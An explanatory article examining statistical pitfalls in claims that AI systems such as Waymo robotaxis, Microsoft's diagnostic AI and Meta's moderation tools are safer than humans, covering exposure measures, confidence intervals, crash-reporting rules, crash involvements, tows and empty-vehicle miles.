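# Statistical pitfalls in claiming an AI system is safer than the humans it replaces

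## What does it mean to say a machine is safer than a person?

Artificial intelligence now drives cars, diagnoses illness and decides which posts a social network takes down, all work in which human mistakes hurt people. Companies often defend the change by comparing the machine with the people who did the job before. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a system that correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reports that in early tests AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation that broke its rules as its review teams did, while the rate of mistakes fell by more than 60%.

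All three compare the machine's rate of harm with a human benchmark rate. The claim is only as strong as the two rates are comparable.

### The five parts of a claim

To check a claim that a machine is safer than a person, a reader needs to know which system and which humans it compares, which harm it counts, under which conditions, and per what unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, patients examined or posts viewed.

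| | Waymo | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Cars with no human driver | A panel of AI "doctors" that debate a case | "More advanced AI systems", unnamed |
| Humans | Drivers of passenger vehicles in the same cities | Internists and general practitioners | Meta's review teams |
| Harm | Crash with any reported injury | Wrong diagnosis | Missed violation; "mistake", undefined |
| Exposure | Miles (271.3 million through June 2026) | Cases (304) | Not stated |
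| Conditions | Surface streets, no freeways | Simulated work-up of published cases | Early tests on one kind of content |

The gaps differ from field to field. Hospitals usually give cases as hard as Microsoft's to specialists or teams, according to criticism in the American technology press reported by 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. A wrong answer in a simulation is only a proxy for harm, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Meta does not give a number of posts or define a mistake, so nobody outside the company can recalculate either rate.

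Leaving a part out can change whether a claim is true. Waymo has called its robotaxis "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", as quoted in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. The claim specifies a system and a group of humans but not a type of harm. On Waymo's current figures, it is true for crashes with a serious injury or worse, where the human rate is about nineteen times the machine's, but false for injury crashes of any severity, where the human rate is between five and six times the machine's.

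*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, makes a more careful claim. It found that Waymo's vehicles in driverless operation had 68% fewer police-reportable crash involvements per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. A crash is police-reportable if a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and an involvement is one vehicle's part in one crash. The claim includes all five parts, and the study limits it to the vehicles it covered.

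Exposure, or miles driven, is the information most often missing for driving. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but its database does not include mileage. Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily, but according to Axios other companies do not, so their crash counts can't be converted into crash rates.

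### Rates, ratios and intervals

Waymo says its comparison rests on "4 simple counts": crashes and miles for the machine, and crashes and miles for the benchmark. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, measured over enough miles that the uncertainty is negligible. A robotaxi fleet drives 10 million miles there and has 20 injury crashes. Its rate, which is harms divided by exposure, is 2 per million miles. The rate ratio is the machine's rate divided by the benchmark rate, here 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, or 50% fewer injury crashes per mile.

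Crashes depend partly on luck, so the same fleet driving in the same way might have had 15 crashes, or 26. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values compatible with the data. Strictly, the 95% means that if many fleets repeated the exercise, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. For a count of 20 crashes, the exact Poisson interval, the standard method for rare independent events, runs from 12.2 to 30.9, which puts the rate ratio between 0.31 and 0.77.

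The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of crashes. Two more invented fleets in the same city make the point:

| Fleet | Crashes | Million miles | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.77 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| C | 380 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.86 to 1.05 |

Fleet A's results show superiority, because the whole interval lies below 1, the value at which machine and human do equally well. Fleet B has the same rate ratio, but its results are inconclusive, because the data fit both a machine far safer than people and one 80% more dangerous. Fleet C's results don't show that it is better than human drivers, but they can show non-inferiority, which means that it is not worse by more than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. If they chose a rate ratio of 1.1, fleet C passes, because its interval ends at 1.05. If they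 chose the margin after seeing the data, the test would be worthless, since some margin always fits. Waymo plots its own results as percentage differences, so 0% takes the place of 1.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. Suppose that people in the invented city do 80% of their driving by day, with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, and 20% by night, with 10. The average is 4, as before. If fleet A drives only by day, its proper benchmark is 2.5, its rate ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the interval now runs from 0.49 to 1.24. Because this interval includes 1, the data no longer show that the fleet is safer. The original comparison was distorted by confounding, which occurs when a factor that affects harm, here darkness, differs between the two sides. With 4 as the benchmark, more miles would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong ratio.

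### Two kinds of mistake

A crash count has one column. Doctors and moderators sort cases, and they can go wrong in two directions, by missing what is there or by finding what is not. Their results need a table with four cells. In this invented one, an AI moderator examines 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules:

| | Post breaks the rules | Post is within the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
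| AI removes it | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| AI leaves it up | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that the system catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly passes, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Prevalence is the share of all posts examined that are violations, here 1%. The same table would describe a diagnostic test if the posts were patients and the violation were a disease.

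"The rate of mistakes" has at least three meanings here. The AI is wrong in 505 of its 10,000 decisions, about 5%. It removes 495 of the 9,900 acceptable posts, which is also 5%. But 495 of the 585 posts it removes should have stayed up, so 85% of its removals are wrong. The first measure is also misleading because a moderator who removed nothing would be wrong on only 100 of the 10,000 posts, a fifth of the AI's error rate, while catching no violations.

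The third measure, the share of removals that are mistakes, can change greatly with prevalence alone. If 10% of the posts in a batch break the rules, the same AI removes 900 of them rightly and 450 acceptable posts wrongly. The share drops from 85% to 33%, a fall of about 60%, although the AI has not improved. Meta's fall of more than 60% may well reflect a real gain, but readers of the announcement cannot rule out a difference in the posts. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* mentions smaller gains in internal tests on other material, where language models made 13% fewer errors on average and found 10% more violations.

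### Positive risk balance and "safe enough"

Engineers who work on automated driving call the minimum standard a positive risk balance. The safety engineer Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, defines it as a risk no worse than that of a human-driven vehicle, which people usually measure in incidents per mile. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving used stronger words in 2017, holding that licensing was unjustifiable unless the systems promised less harm than human driving.

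Claiming that an AI system causes "less harm" than people means claiming superiority. Showing that it is "no worse" takes practically the same evidence if the non-inferiority margin is zero, because the whole confidence interval for the ratio of AI to human harm rates must still lie at or below 1. Anyone who wants an easier test has to set a margin that states how much extra harm would be tolerable.

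Whether a machine is safe enough to put on the road is a separate question. Koopman imagines that all American cars become autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. The risk balance is strongly positive, but Koopman doubts that the public would accept the result. The usual regulatory standard, absence of unreasonable risk, would rule out these cars because it forbids specific, identifiable defects of the kind that lead to a recall. But a fleet that drove exactly like an average 18-year-old might have no identifiable defect, and it could still make the roads more dangerous if it replaced most drivers. Neither standard implies the other, and ISO (2020), the international standards body, lists both in a technical report on automated driving.

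Koopman proposes treating a positive risk balance as one constraint among several. The others include not substantially shifting risk onto an identifiable group of road users, obeying road rules, and driving as defensively as a competent professional. Exceeding one constraint does not make up for failing to meet another.

The school crossing example will not persuade someone who counts only lives, because 30,000 people a year who would otherwise have died are still alive. Much of Koopman's case concerns how the public would react, but Koopman also argues, independently of public opinion, that a single total lets safety gains for one group offset losses for another. Crash data cannot settle that ethical disagreement. Given enough miles, the data can establish whether the system causes less of a stated harm than human drivers do.

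### The 94% shortcut

One popular argument for a positive risk balance uses no data on machines. It is that human error causes 94% of crashes, so removing the human driver will prevent most crashes. NHTSA once made this argument. Vice's *famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* quotes a page on the agency's website that based the promise of automated vehicles on "one critical and tragic fact", the 94% figure.

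The 94% figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a short statistical summary. Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators examined 5,470 crashes at the scene, a sample representing about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. They normally assigned each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes (±2.2 percentage points), and to the vehicle, the environment and "unknown" in about 2% each. The summary describes the critical reason as often the last failure in a causal chain and says it is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

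Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) drew attention to that caveat. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (the federal accident investigator), called the statistic misleading and asked the Transportation Department to stop using it (TTNews, *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*). NHTSA removed the figure from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

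The inference fails partly because a crash can have several causes, and recording one reason per crash leaves out all but the last. If a driver misjudges a bend on worn tyres, the crash is recorded as driver error. The survey was also likely to miss vehicle faults, since investigators looked only at the outside of the car. A Maine resident nonetheless submitted the summary to the state legislature, using the 2% figure for mechanical failure to argue against vehicle safety inspections.

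Suppose, though, that the 94% did measure causes. A machine that replaces the driver will avoid some share of those crashes, *e*, and will add some of its own, *m*, expressed as a fraction of the human crash rate. The rate ratio is then

rate ratio = 1 − 0.94*e* + *m*

The shortcut assumes that the machine avoids every human-error crash (*e* = 1) and adds no new ones (*m* = 0), which gives a ratio of 0.06. If the machine avoids 80% of the human-error crashes and adds new ones equal to 30% of the human rate, the ratio is 0.55. If the new crashes equal 80% of the human rate, the ratio is 1.05 and the machine is worse than the people it replaced. A survey of human crashes contains no information about *m*. Failures to recognise a hazard were the largest group of driver errors in the survey, at 41%, and software can fail at that too. Koopman lists robotaxis that drive into flood water or enter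 closed construction areas.

*e* also does not reach 1 while other people are still driving. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo vehicles rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

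## How do robotaxi studies count crashes on each side?

Counts of robotaxi crashes and human crashes come from different records. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, including many that did almost no damage, while human crashes usually enter the data only if the police file a report. Waymo mainly adjusts for this by raising the human count to allow for crashes that were not reported to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) instead removed robotaxi crashes that a person would probably not have reported.

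### The federal reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order applies if the automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of a crash. The company must then report the crash if someone was killed or sent for medical treatment, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was struck, an airbag went off, a vehicle was towed, or property damage reached a set amount. Until June 2025, any property damage was enough. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that a robotaxi counted as having crashed if it scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

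Raw counts from these reports make robotaxis look worse than they are, because the reports include even minor scrapes, while the human figures include only crashes that reached the police. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used for the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads with no human driver aboard between 2021 and 2024. They drove about 50 million miles in that time, which works out to about 7.4 crashes per million miles. Police records give human drivers in the same areas 4.06 crash involvements per million miles, so the raw robotaxi rate is over 80% higher.

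The number of reports also exceeds the number of crashes because several companies may report the same crash, as NHTSA warns. General Motors filed its own report for each crash of Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, and the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers did the same for crashes in supervised driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) started with 3,773 filings from all companies. Newer versions had replaced 437 of these, and after some exclusions, another 363 described a crash already in the data.

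Even an accurate crash count is of little use without the number of miles driven. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet there grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

Companies also record driverless crashes differently, so filtering by driver type can miss some. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the driver, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 gives 455 from Waymo and one from the rest of the industry.

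Raw counts of human crashes, by contrast, are too low. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Some fall below the damage threshold for a police report, which is $1,000 in many states, and some drivers don't report crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums. A robotaxi company is less free to leave crashes unreported, since it risks its business if it breaks the reporting rules.

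In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for robotaxis to $1,000 of damage as well, but only for some crashes. A company must still report smaller amounts of damage if its car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the company need not report a crash if another driver hits the robotaxi, does less than $1,000 of damage and causes no other serious consequence. Robotaxis are hit far more often than they hit other vehicles, so the number of reports can fall without any change in how the cars drive. The robotaxi's share of the blame can also appear to rise, because the minor crashes in which it hit something stay in the data.

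Because of this change, Waymo stopped comparing crashes with any damage or injury. Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes that no human benchmark has the same lopsided rule. It already considered this benchmark its least trustworthy, and its website illustrates the problem by giving two figures for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%. Using the higher figure instead of the lower one would raise the estimated number of human property-damage crashes by about a third.

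### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo now focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which companies had to report both before and after the reporting rules changed. Its method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by its own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered 56.7 million miles.

To count robotaxi crashes, Waymo starts with its reports under the federal order and keeps only the crashes in which something touched a Waymo vehicle in traffic. It excludes its vehicles that were in legal parking spaces or that nothing touched, because police data leave out such vehicles too. So if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the crash does not count against Waymo, just as it would not count against a human driver who did the same.

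Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, then reweights the result towards the areas where its cars drive most. Both the Waymo and human counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The latest results cover the 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and Waymo had published nothing newer by late November.

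| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo also expresses the injury result as 841 fewer crashes. Combined with the percentage reduction, this implies that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo had about 183. For crashes causing serious injury or worse, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo.

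The injury row includes any crash that hurt someone, inside or outside the Waymo vehicle. It is the only row adjusted for underreporting. NHTSA estimates that police never learn of 32% of injury crashes, so the full number can be estimated by dividing the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. If Waymo adjusts this way, its unadjusted benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

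The true figure could be above or below 82%. The 32% is a national estimate from several sources, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the estimate. Teoh and colleagues add that such adjustments assume the crashes people don't report resemble the minor ones that robotaxi companies do. But the adjustment accounts for only eight percentage points of the result, and without it Waymo would still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

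The airbag and serious-injury rows count only the human crashes that police recorded. Some crashes of these kinds probably go unreported too, which would make the human rate too low and Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

The serious-injury row counts crashes differently on each side, in a way that favours Waymo. A human driver's crash counts if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. A Waymo crash counts only if the company listed the injury as serious or fatal in its federal report and the police then recorded it as incapacitating or fatal. A crash that Waymo reported as moderate but the police recorded as incapacitating would be left out. If Waymo can't get the police report in time, it marks the crash's status as "unknown". The count is only about three crashes, so one more would raise the rate by a third. Even ten more would make 13 against 58, or 78% fewer,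 so these rules could change the 95% figure but are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Crashes and crash involvements

All these rates count crash involvements, not crashes. When two human-driven cars collide, both are involved and the human mileage total includes both cars' miles, but when a robotaxi collides with a human-driven car, the fleet's total includes only the robotaxi's miles.

Waymo illustrates the error with an example. Two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, although each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi also drives 100 miles and then collides with somebody outside its fleet, so its rate is 1 per 100 miles. The robotaxi looks twice as dangerous as the two people, although its record is the same as each of theirs.

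The error is nearly as large with national figures. In 2022, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crash involvements, counting each vehicle in a crash separately. A fleet with exactly the average involvement rate would look 78% worse than average if it were compared with the crash rate. The mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list only the number of crashes.

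Counting crashes for human drivers but crash involvements for robotaxis can also hide a real advantage. Teoh and colleagues found a 68% reduction by comparing 1.28 crash involvements per million miles for Waymo with 4.06 for human drivers. If they had divided the human figure by the national average of 1.78 vehicles per crash, it would have fallen to 2.29, and the reduction to 44%.

Comparing miles between crashes, the inverse of crashes per mile, can also mislead, because the same difference in miles can correspond to different reductions in the crash rate. Waymo quotes an example from a checklist of good practice for these studies. One system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmark by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

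### The IIHS recount

Teoh and colleagues left the police count of human crashes unadjusted and counted only the robotaxi crashes they judged to be police-reportable. They based each judgment on the company's narrative of the crash and assumed the car had no company name on its sides and no expensive sensors. Two of the three researchers had to agree on a case, and all three discussed any case without that agreement.

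| Stage, July 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Records from all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Possibly police-reportable | 159 |
| Of these, Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Of these, with no human driver | 64 |

The researchers cut the count from 977 to 736 by removing incidents on private property, incidents in which a person was driving, and events such as a parking gate's arm hitting the car. They also removed two cases whose narratives were too incomplete to assess. They judged 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to be police-reportable or possibly so. A crash always qualified if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if a person complained of pain and then left the scene.

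The 64 crashes happened in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The rate ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The figures pool four cities, though Austin contributed only two of the 64 crashes.

The weakest part of the method is the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, and the confidence interval does not account for it. Teoh and colleagues were sure of only 25 of the 64 crashes and classed the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 would have put Waymo's crash rate 88% below that of human drivers, so including the doubtful cases made Waymo look less safe.

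The greater danger is that the researchers dismissed crashes that people would have reported. They checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of those they judged not reportable. They concluded that their method was conservative, meaning that it probably counted too many robotaxi crashes. The percentages don't support this conclusion well. The "not reportable" group had 577 crashes, so about 92 of them showed signs of police involvement. The total across all three groups was about 180, which is more than the 159 crashes the researchers kept. However, police involvement doesn't always lead to a filed report, and officers may take more interest in a crash when one of the cars has no driver.

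Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply a similar written test to the narratives. In a sample restricted in the same way as the IIHS one, the model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. Jang found that the narratives, which the companies write, often leave out facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. Of the 512 crashes whose reports named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not reportable, 237 of them because the narrative did not mention the police.

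None of this comes close to reversing the result. If Waymo's count rose in proportion to either the police-involvement figure or Jang's, its rate would still be at least 60% below the human one. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64. The gap would close only if the researchers were wrong about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged not reportable.

Errors in the human crash counts probably make Waymo look worse by comparison. Drivers often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report, and the study did not adjust for these unreported crashes. Waymo says California's police data also systematically miss crashes with only property damage, and gave this as a reason it no longer shows police-reported crashes on its website.

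### Seven crashes of unknown severity

Teoh and colleagues reported a larger reduction, 81%, for injury crashes. Waymo had 14 crashes with a known injury, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers. The calculation excludes another seven of the 64 crashes, whose injury severity was "unknown".

Some of these seven crashes probably hurt someone. In 2024, after outside researchers contacted Waymo about its data, the company found that it had also been leaving out "unknown" crashes, even where somebody had reported an injury and only its severity was unclear. A review of the narratives and definitions added eight injury crashes, including one in which a minibike tumbled into a Waymo car's lane after its rider fell off. As a group, the unknown-severity crashes in the IIHS data look more like injury crashes than crashes without injuries. The researchers judged 70% of them possibly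 police-reportable, compared with 45% of crashes with minor injuries and 16% of those with none.

The harshest test for Waymo is to count all seven of its cases of unknown severity as injuries, but none of the human drivers' unknown cases. The police records also contain 43,358 human involvements of unknown severity, so a fairer test is to count the unknowns as injuries on both sides.

| Unknown-severity crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
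|---|---|---|---|
| Left out on both sides | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |
| Injuries for Waymo only | 0.42 | 1.49 | 72% fewer |
| Injuries on both sides | 0.42 | 1.68 | 75% fewer |

In the harshest version, accounting only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. Waymo therefore had fewer injury crashes per mile however one treats the unknowns, but "about 70 to 80% fewer" describes the evidence better than 81%. Part of the difference is because nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes were empty.

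These results are close to the 74% that Waymo's newer data give without the underreporting adjustment. The agreement is reassuring about the choice of method, since one approach raises the human crash count and the other lowers the robotaxi count. But both studies rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so an error in those data would affect both results. Insurance claims provide a more independent check.

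### Why tow trucks are a poor measure of severity

A human-driven car that is towed from a crash usually can't be driven, so researchers can use tows to separate serious crashes from scrapes. The federal order also treats a tow as a reason to report a crash. But tows are an unreliable sign of severity for robotaxis. Jang examined 2,450 crashes from all companies through August 2026 and found 791 in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed.

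Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the robotaxi is usually the struck vehicle and is often standing still. Jang attributes the difference to companies recovering any car that can no longer drive itself. A person would drive home after a light knock, but the same knock can put a robotaxi's sensor out of alignment, and some companies may have policies against resuming the trip.

The rule for counting tows can change the number of severe robotaxi crashes by a factor of three. Jang counted a crash as severe if it caused at least a minor visible injury, set off an airbag or led to a tow, and then varied which tows counted. Including every tow gives 1,052 severe crashes, including only tows of the other party's vehicle gives 384, and ignoring tows gives 319.

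The choice of which tows to count can also change findings about the types of crashes robotaxis have. Most companies publish no mileage, so Jang compared the mix of crash types with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. When every tow counts, reversing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of severe robotaxi crashes as of human ones, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way make up 2.2 times as large a share. When only the other party's tow counts, no reversing crashes are left, and the figure for sideswipes falls to 0.34. The results under the first rule mostly reflect how companies collect their cars, so an analyst who used it might wrongly conclude that robotaxis have a special problem with reversing.

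Ignoring the robotaxi's tow also has a drawback, because it leaves out crashes that wrecked the robotaxi without hurting anyone or setting off an airbag. Jang therefore accepted a difference only if it appeared under all three tow rules and under the broader test of what people would report to the police. Two differences met this standard. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These shares don't show whether robotaxis crash less often.

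The tow problem has little effect on the Waymo and IIHS results. None of Waymo's four published outcomes depends on a tow, and Teoh and colleagues considered why a car was towed before judging whether a person would have called the police.

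## Safer per mile, per trip, per passenger or per resident?

The Waymo and IIHS comparisons both divide crashes by vehicle miles, which is standard practice. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues count nearly 20 studies from the past decade that compare automated vehicles with a benchmark, all using miles. But vehicle miles don't show how many people a car carries or whether its trip replaced another car's or added to the traffic, so whether a fleet is safer than human drivers can depend on the measure of exposure.

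### What makes a good exposure measure?

Scanlon and colleagues borrow their criteria for a measure of exposure from actuaries, who set insurance premiums. The measure should be directly proportional to expected loss, so that doubling the exposure doubles the expected harm. It should also be objective, cheap to obtain and easy to verify. Less importantly, it should have been used before, so that new results can be compared with old ones.

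Vehicle miles are familiar and easy to collect and check, but they are only roughly proportional to risk. A car waiting at a red light adds no miles, but another car can still hit it. In 28 of the 64 police-reportable driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo vehicle had stopped before the crash. Measuring by hours would include the waiting time, but the federal order doesn't require companies to report hours. Hours also favour slow cars. If two cars have the same number of crashes per mile, the slower one has fewer per hour.

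Trips and passenger miles measure how much transport people get. A passenger mile is one person carried for one mile, so a car carrying two people covers two passenger miles for every vehicle mile.

An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Human drivers in a city cover 100 million miles and have 400 injury crashes. Their cars carry an average of 1.5 people, including the driver, and travel at 25 mph. A robotaxi fleet covers 10 million miles at 20 mph and has 30 injury crashes. It runs empty for half its miles and carries an average of 1.4 passengers for the rest, for a total of 7 million passenger miles. Trips in both groups are 5 miles long, not counting the robotaxis' empty miles.

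| Injury crashes per million | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Vehicle hours | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Trips | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| Passenger miles | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.61 |

The fleet has 25% fewer injury crashes per vehicle mile but 61% more per passenger mile. The two ratios are linked:

ratio per passenger mile = ratio per vehicle mile × (people per human-driven car ÷ people per robotaxi)

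For this fleet, the ratio per passenger mile is 0.75 × (1.5 ÷ 0.7) = 1.61. To be at least as safe as human drivers per passenger mile, the fleet would need a ratio per vehicle mile of 0.47 or lower.

The right measure depends on the decision. A passing robotaxi is equally dangerous to a cyclist whether or not anyone is inside, so vehicle miles are a suitable measure of risk to cyclists. A city that wants to know how many crashes result from moving people around should use trips or passenger miles and include crashes on empty miles, because a robotaxi has to drive to its next customer. A rider comparing two taxis wants to know the risk of being hurt on one trip. None of the four rows shows that risk, because they include injuries to everyone in the crash.

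### How often Waymo's cars run empty

California requires robotaxi companies to report their passenger service every quarter. The companies redact much of the public version, but it still shows monthly trips, passengers and miles. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* used these reports to study Waymo from August 2023 to December 2025. Waymo's cars drove 86.3 million miles there and completed 13.8 million trips, with about 1.4 passengers per trip. They had a passenger aboard for only 53.6% of the miles. For the rest, they were driving to a pick-up, repositioning or waiting for a request.

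The share of miles with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, then levelled off. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that human ride-hailing drivers also cover more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger, though the driver is still in the car.

These figures imply that Waymo carried about 0.75 passengers per vehicle mile in California, if large and small groups travel equally far. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes per vehicle mile than human drivers, a ratio of 0.18. If human-driven cars carry 1.5 people, as in the invented city, the ratio per passenger mile is about 0.36, or 64% fewer injury crashes. Human-driven cars would have to average more than four people, or nearly three without the underreporting adjustment, for Waymo to have the higher injury crash rate per passenger mile.

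The result per trip is similar. A Waymo trip in California took 6.3 miles of driving, 3.4 of them with a passenger. If the same journey in a private car takes 3.4 miles, Waymo has 67% fewer injury crashes per trip (a ratio of 0.33). Driving without a passenger therefore reduces Waymo's advantage but, unlike in the invented example, doesn't eliminate it.

Waymo gives two reasons for not measuring injured people per mile. The federal reports record only the worst injury in each crash, so they can't be used to count injured people. The rate would also fall as a fleet grew, even if its cars crashed just as often, because when two of its cars hit each other, the injured people are counted once but both cars' miles are included. These are good reasons to count crashes instead of injured people, but they don't rule out dividing those crashes by trips or passenger miles.

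### Nobody aboard to be hurt

Empty cars also affect the comparison per vehicle mile, because a crash involving an empty car has fewer people who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 (48%) involved an empty car. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of these caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone aboard.

Jang estimated that occupancy accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Of 167 driverless crashes from several companies, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of the human crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among the driverless crashes with someone aboard, 44% involved an injury, and the gap narrowed to 21.8 points. The estimate is rough because cars carrying customers may use different routes or drive at different times from empty ones.

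The 42% applies to how often a crash causes an injury, not to the number of injury crashes per mile. The IIHS data can be used to estimate how much empty cars affect the per-mile figure. If crashes of unknown severity count as injury crashes, 15 of the 33 crashes with someone aboard caused an injury, compared with 6 of the 31 with an empty car. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries at the same rate as the others, about 14 would have done so instead of 6. Waymo's total would rise from 21 injury crashes to 29, and its reduction in injury crashes per mile would shrink from 75% to about 65%.

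*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Koopman as expecting robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to their occupants as regular taxis, however well they drove. The estimate assumes that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, an average of 0.5 people. A taxi also carries its driver all the time, so its average is 1.5. With California's figures, the averages are 0.75 and 1.75, so the expected harm to occupants is about 43% of a taxi's. Neither estimate covers harm to people outside the car.

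Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, made a similar criticism in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee in February. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports the group's finding that 45% of the crashes in Waymo's federal filings involved no passengers. The group's president, Cathy Chase, argued that this lowers the injury rate by default, and that the lower rate may have nothing to do with how safely the car drives. The group also argued that the airbag figures would be too low, because an empty car often has nothing to trigger its rear or passenger-side airbags.

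Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of its lower injury rate. But it says that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are 82% less frequent than the human benchmark, the same reduction as for injury crashes.

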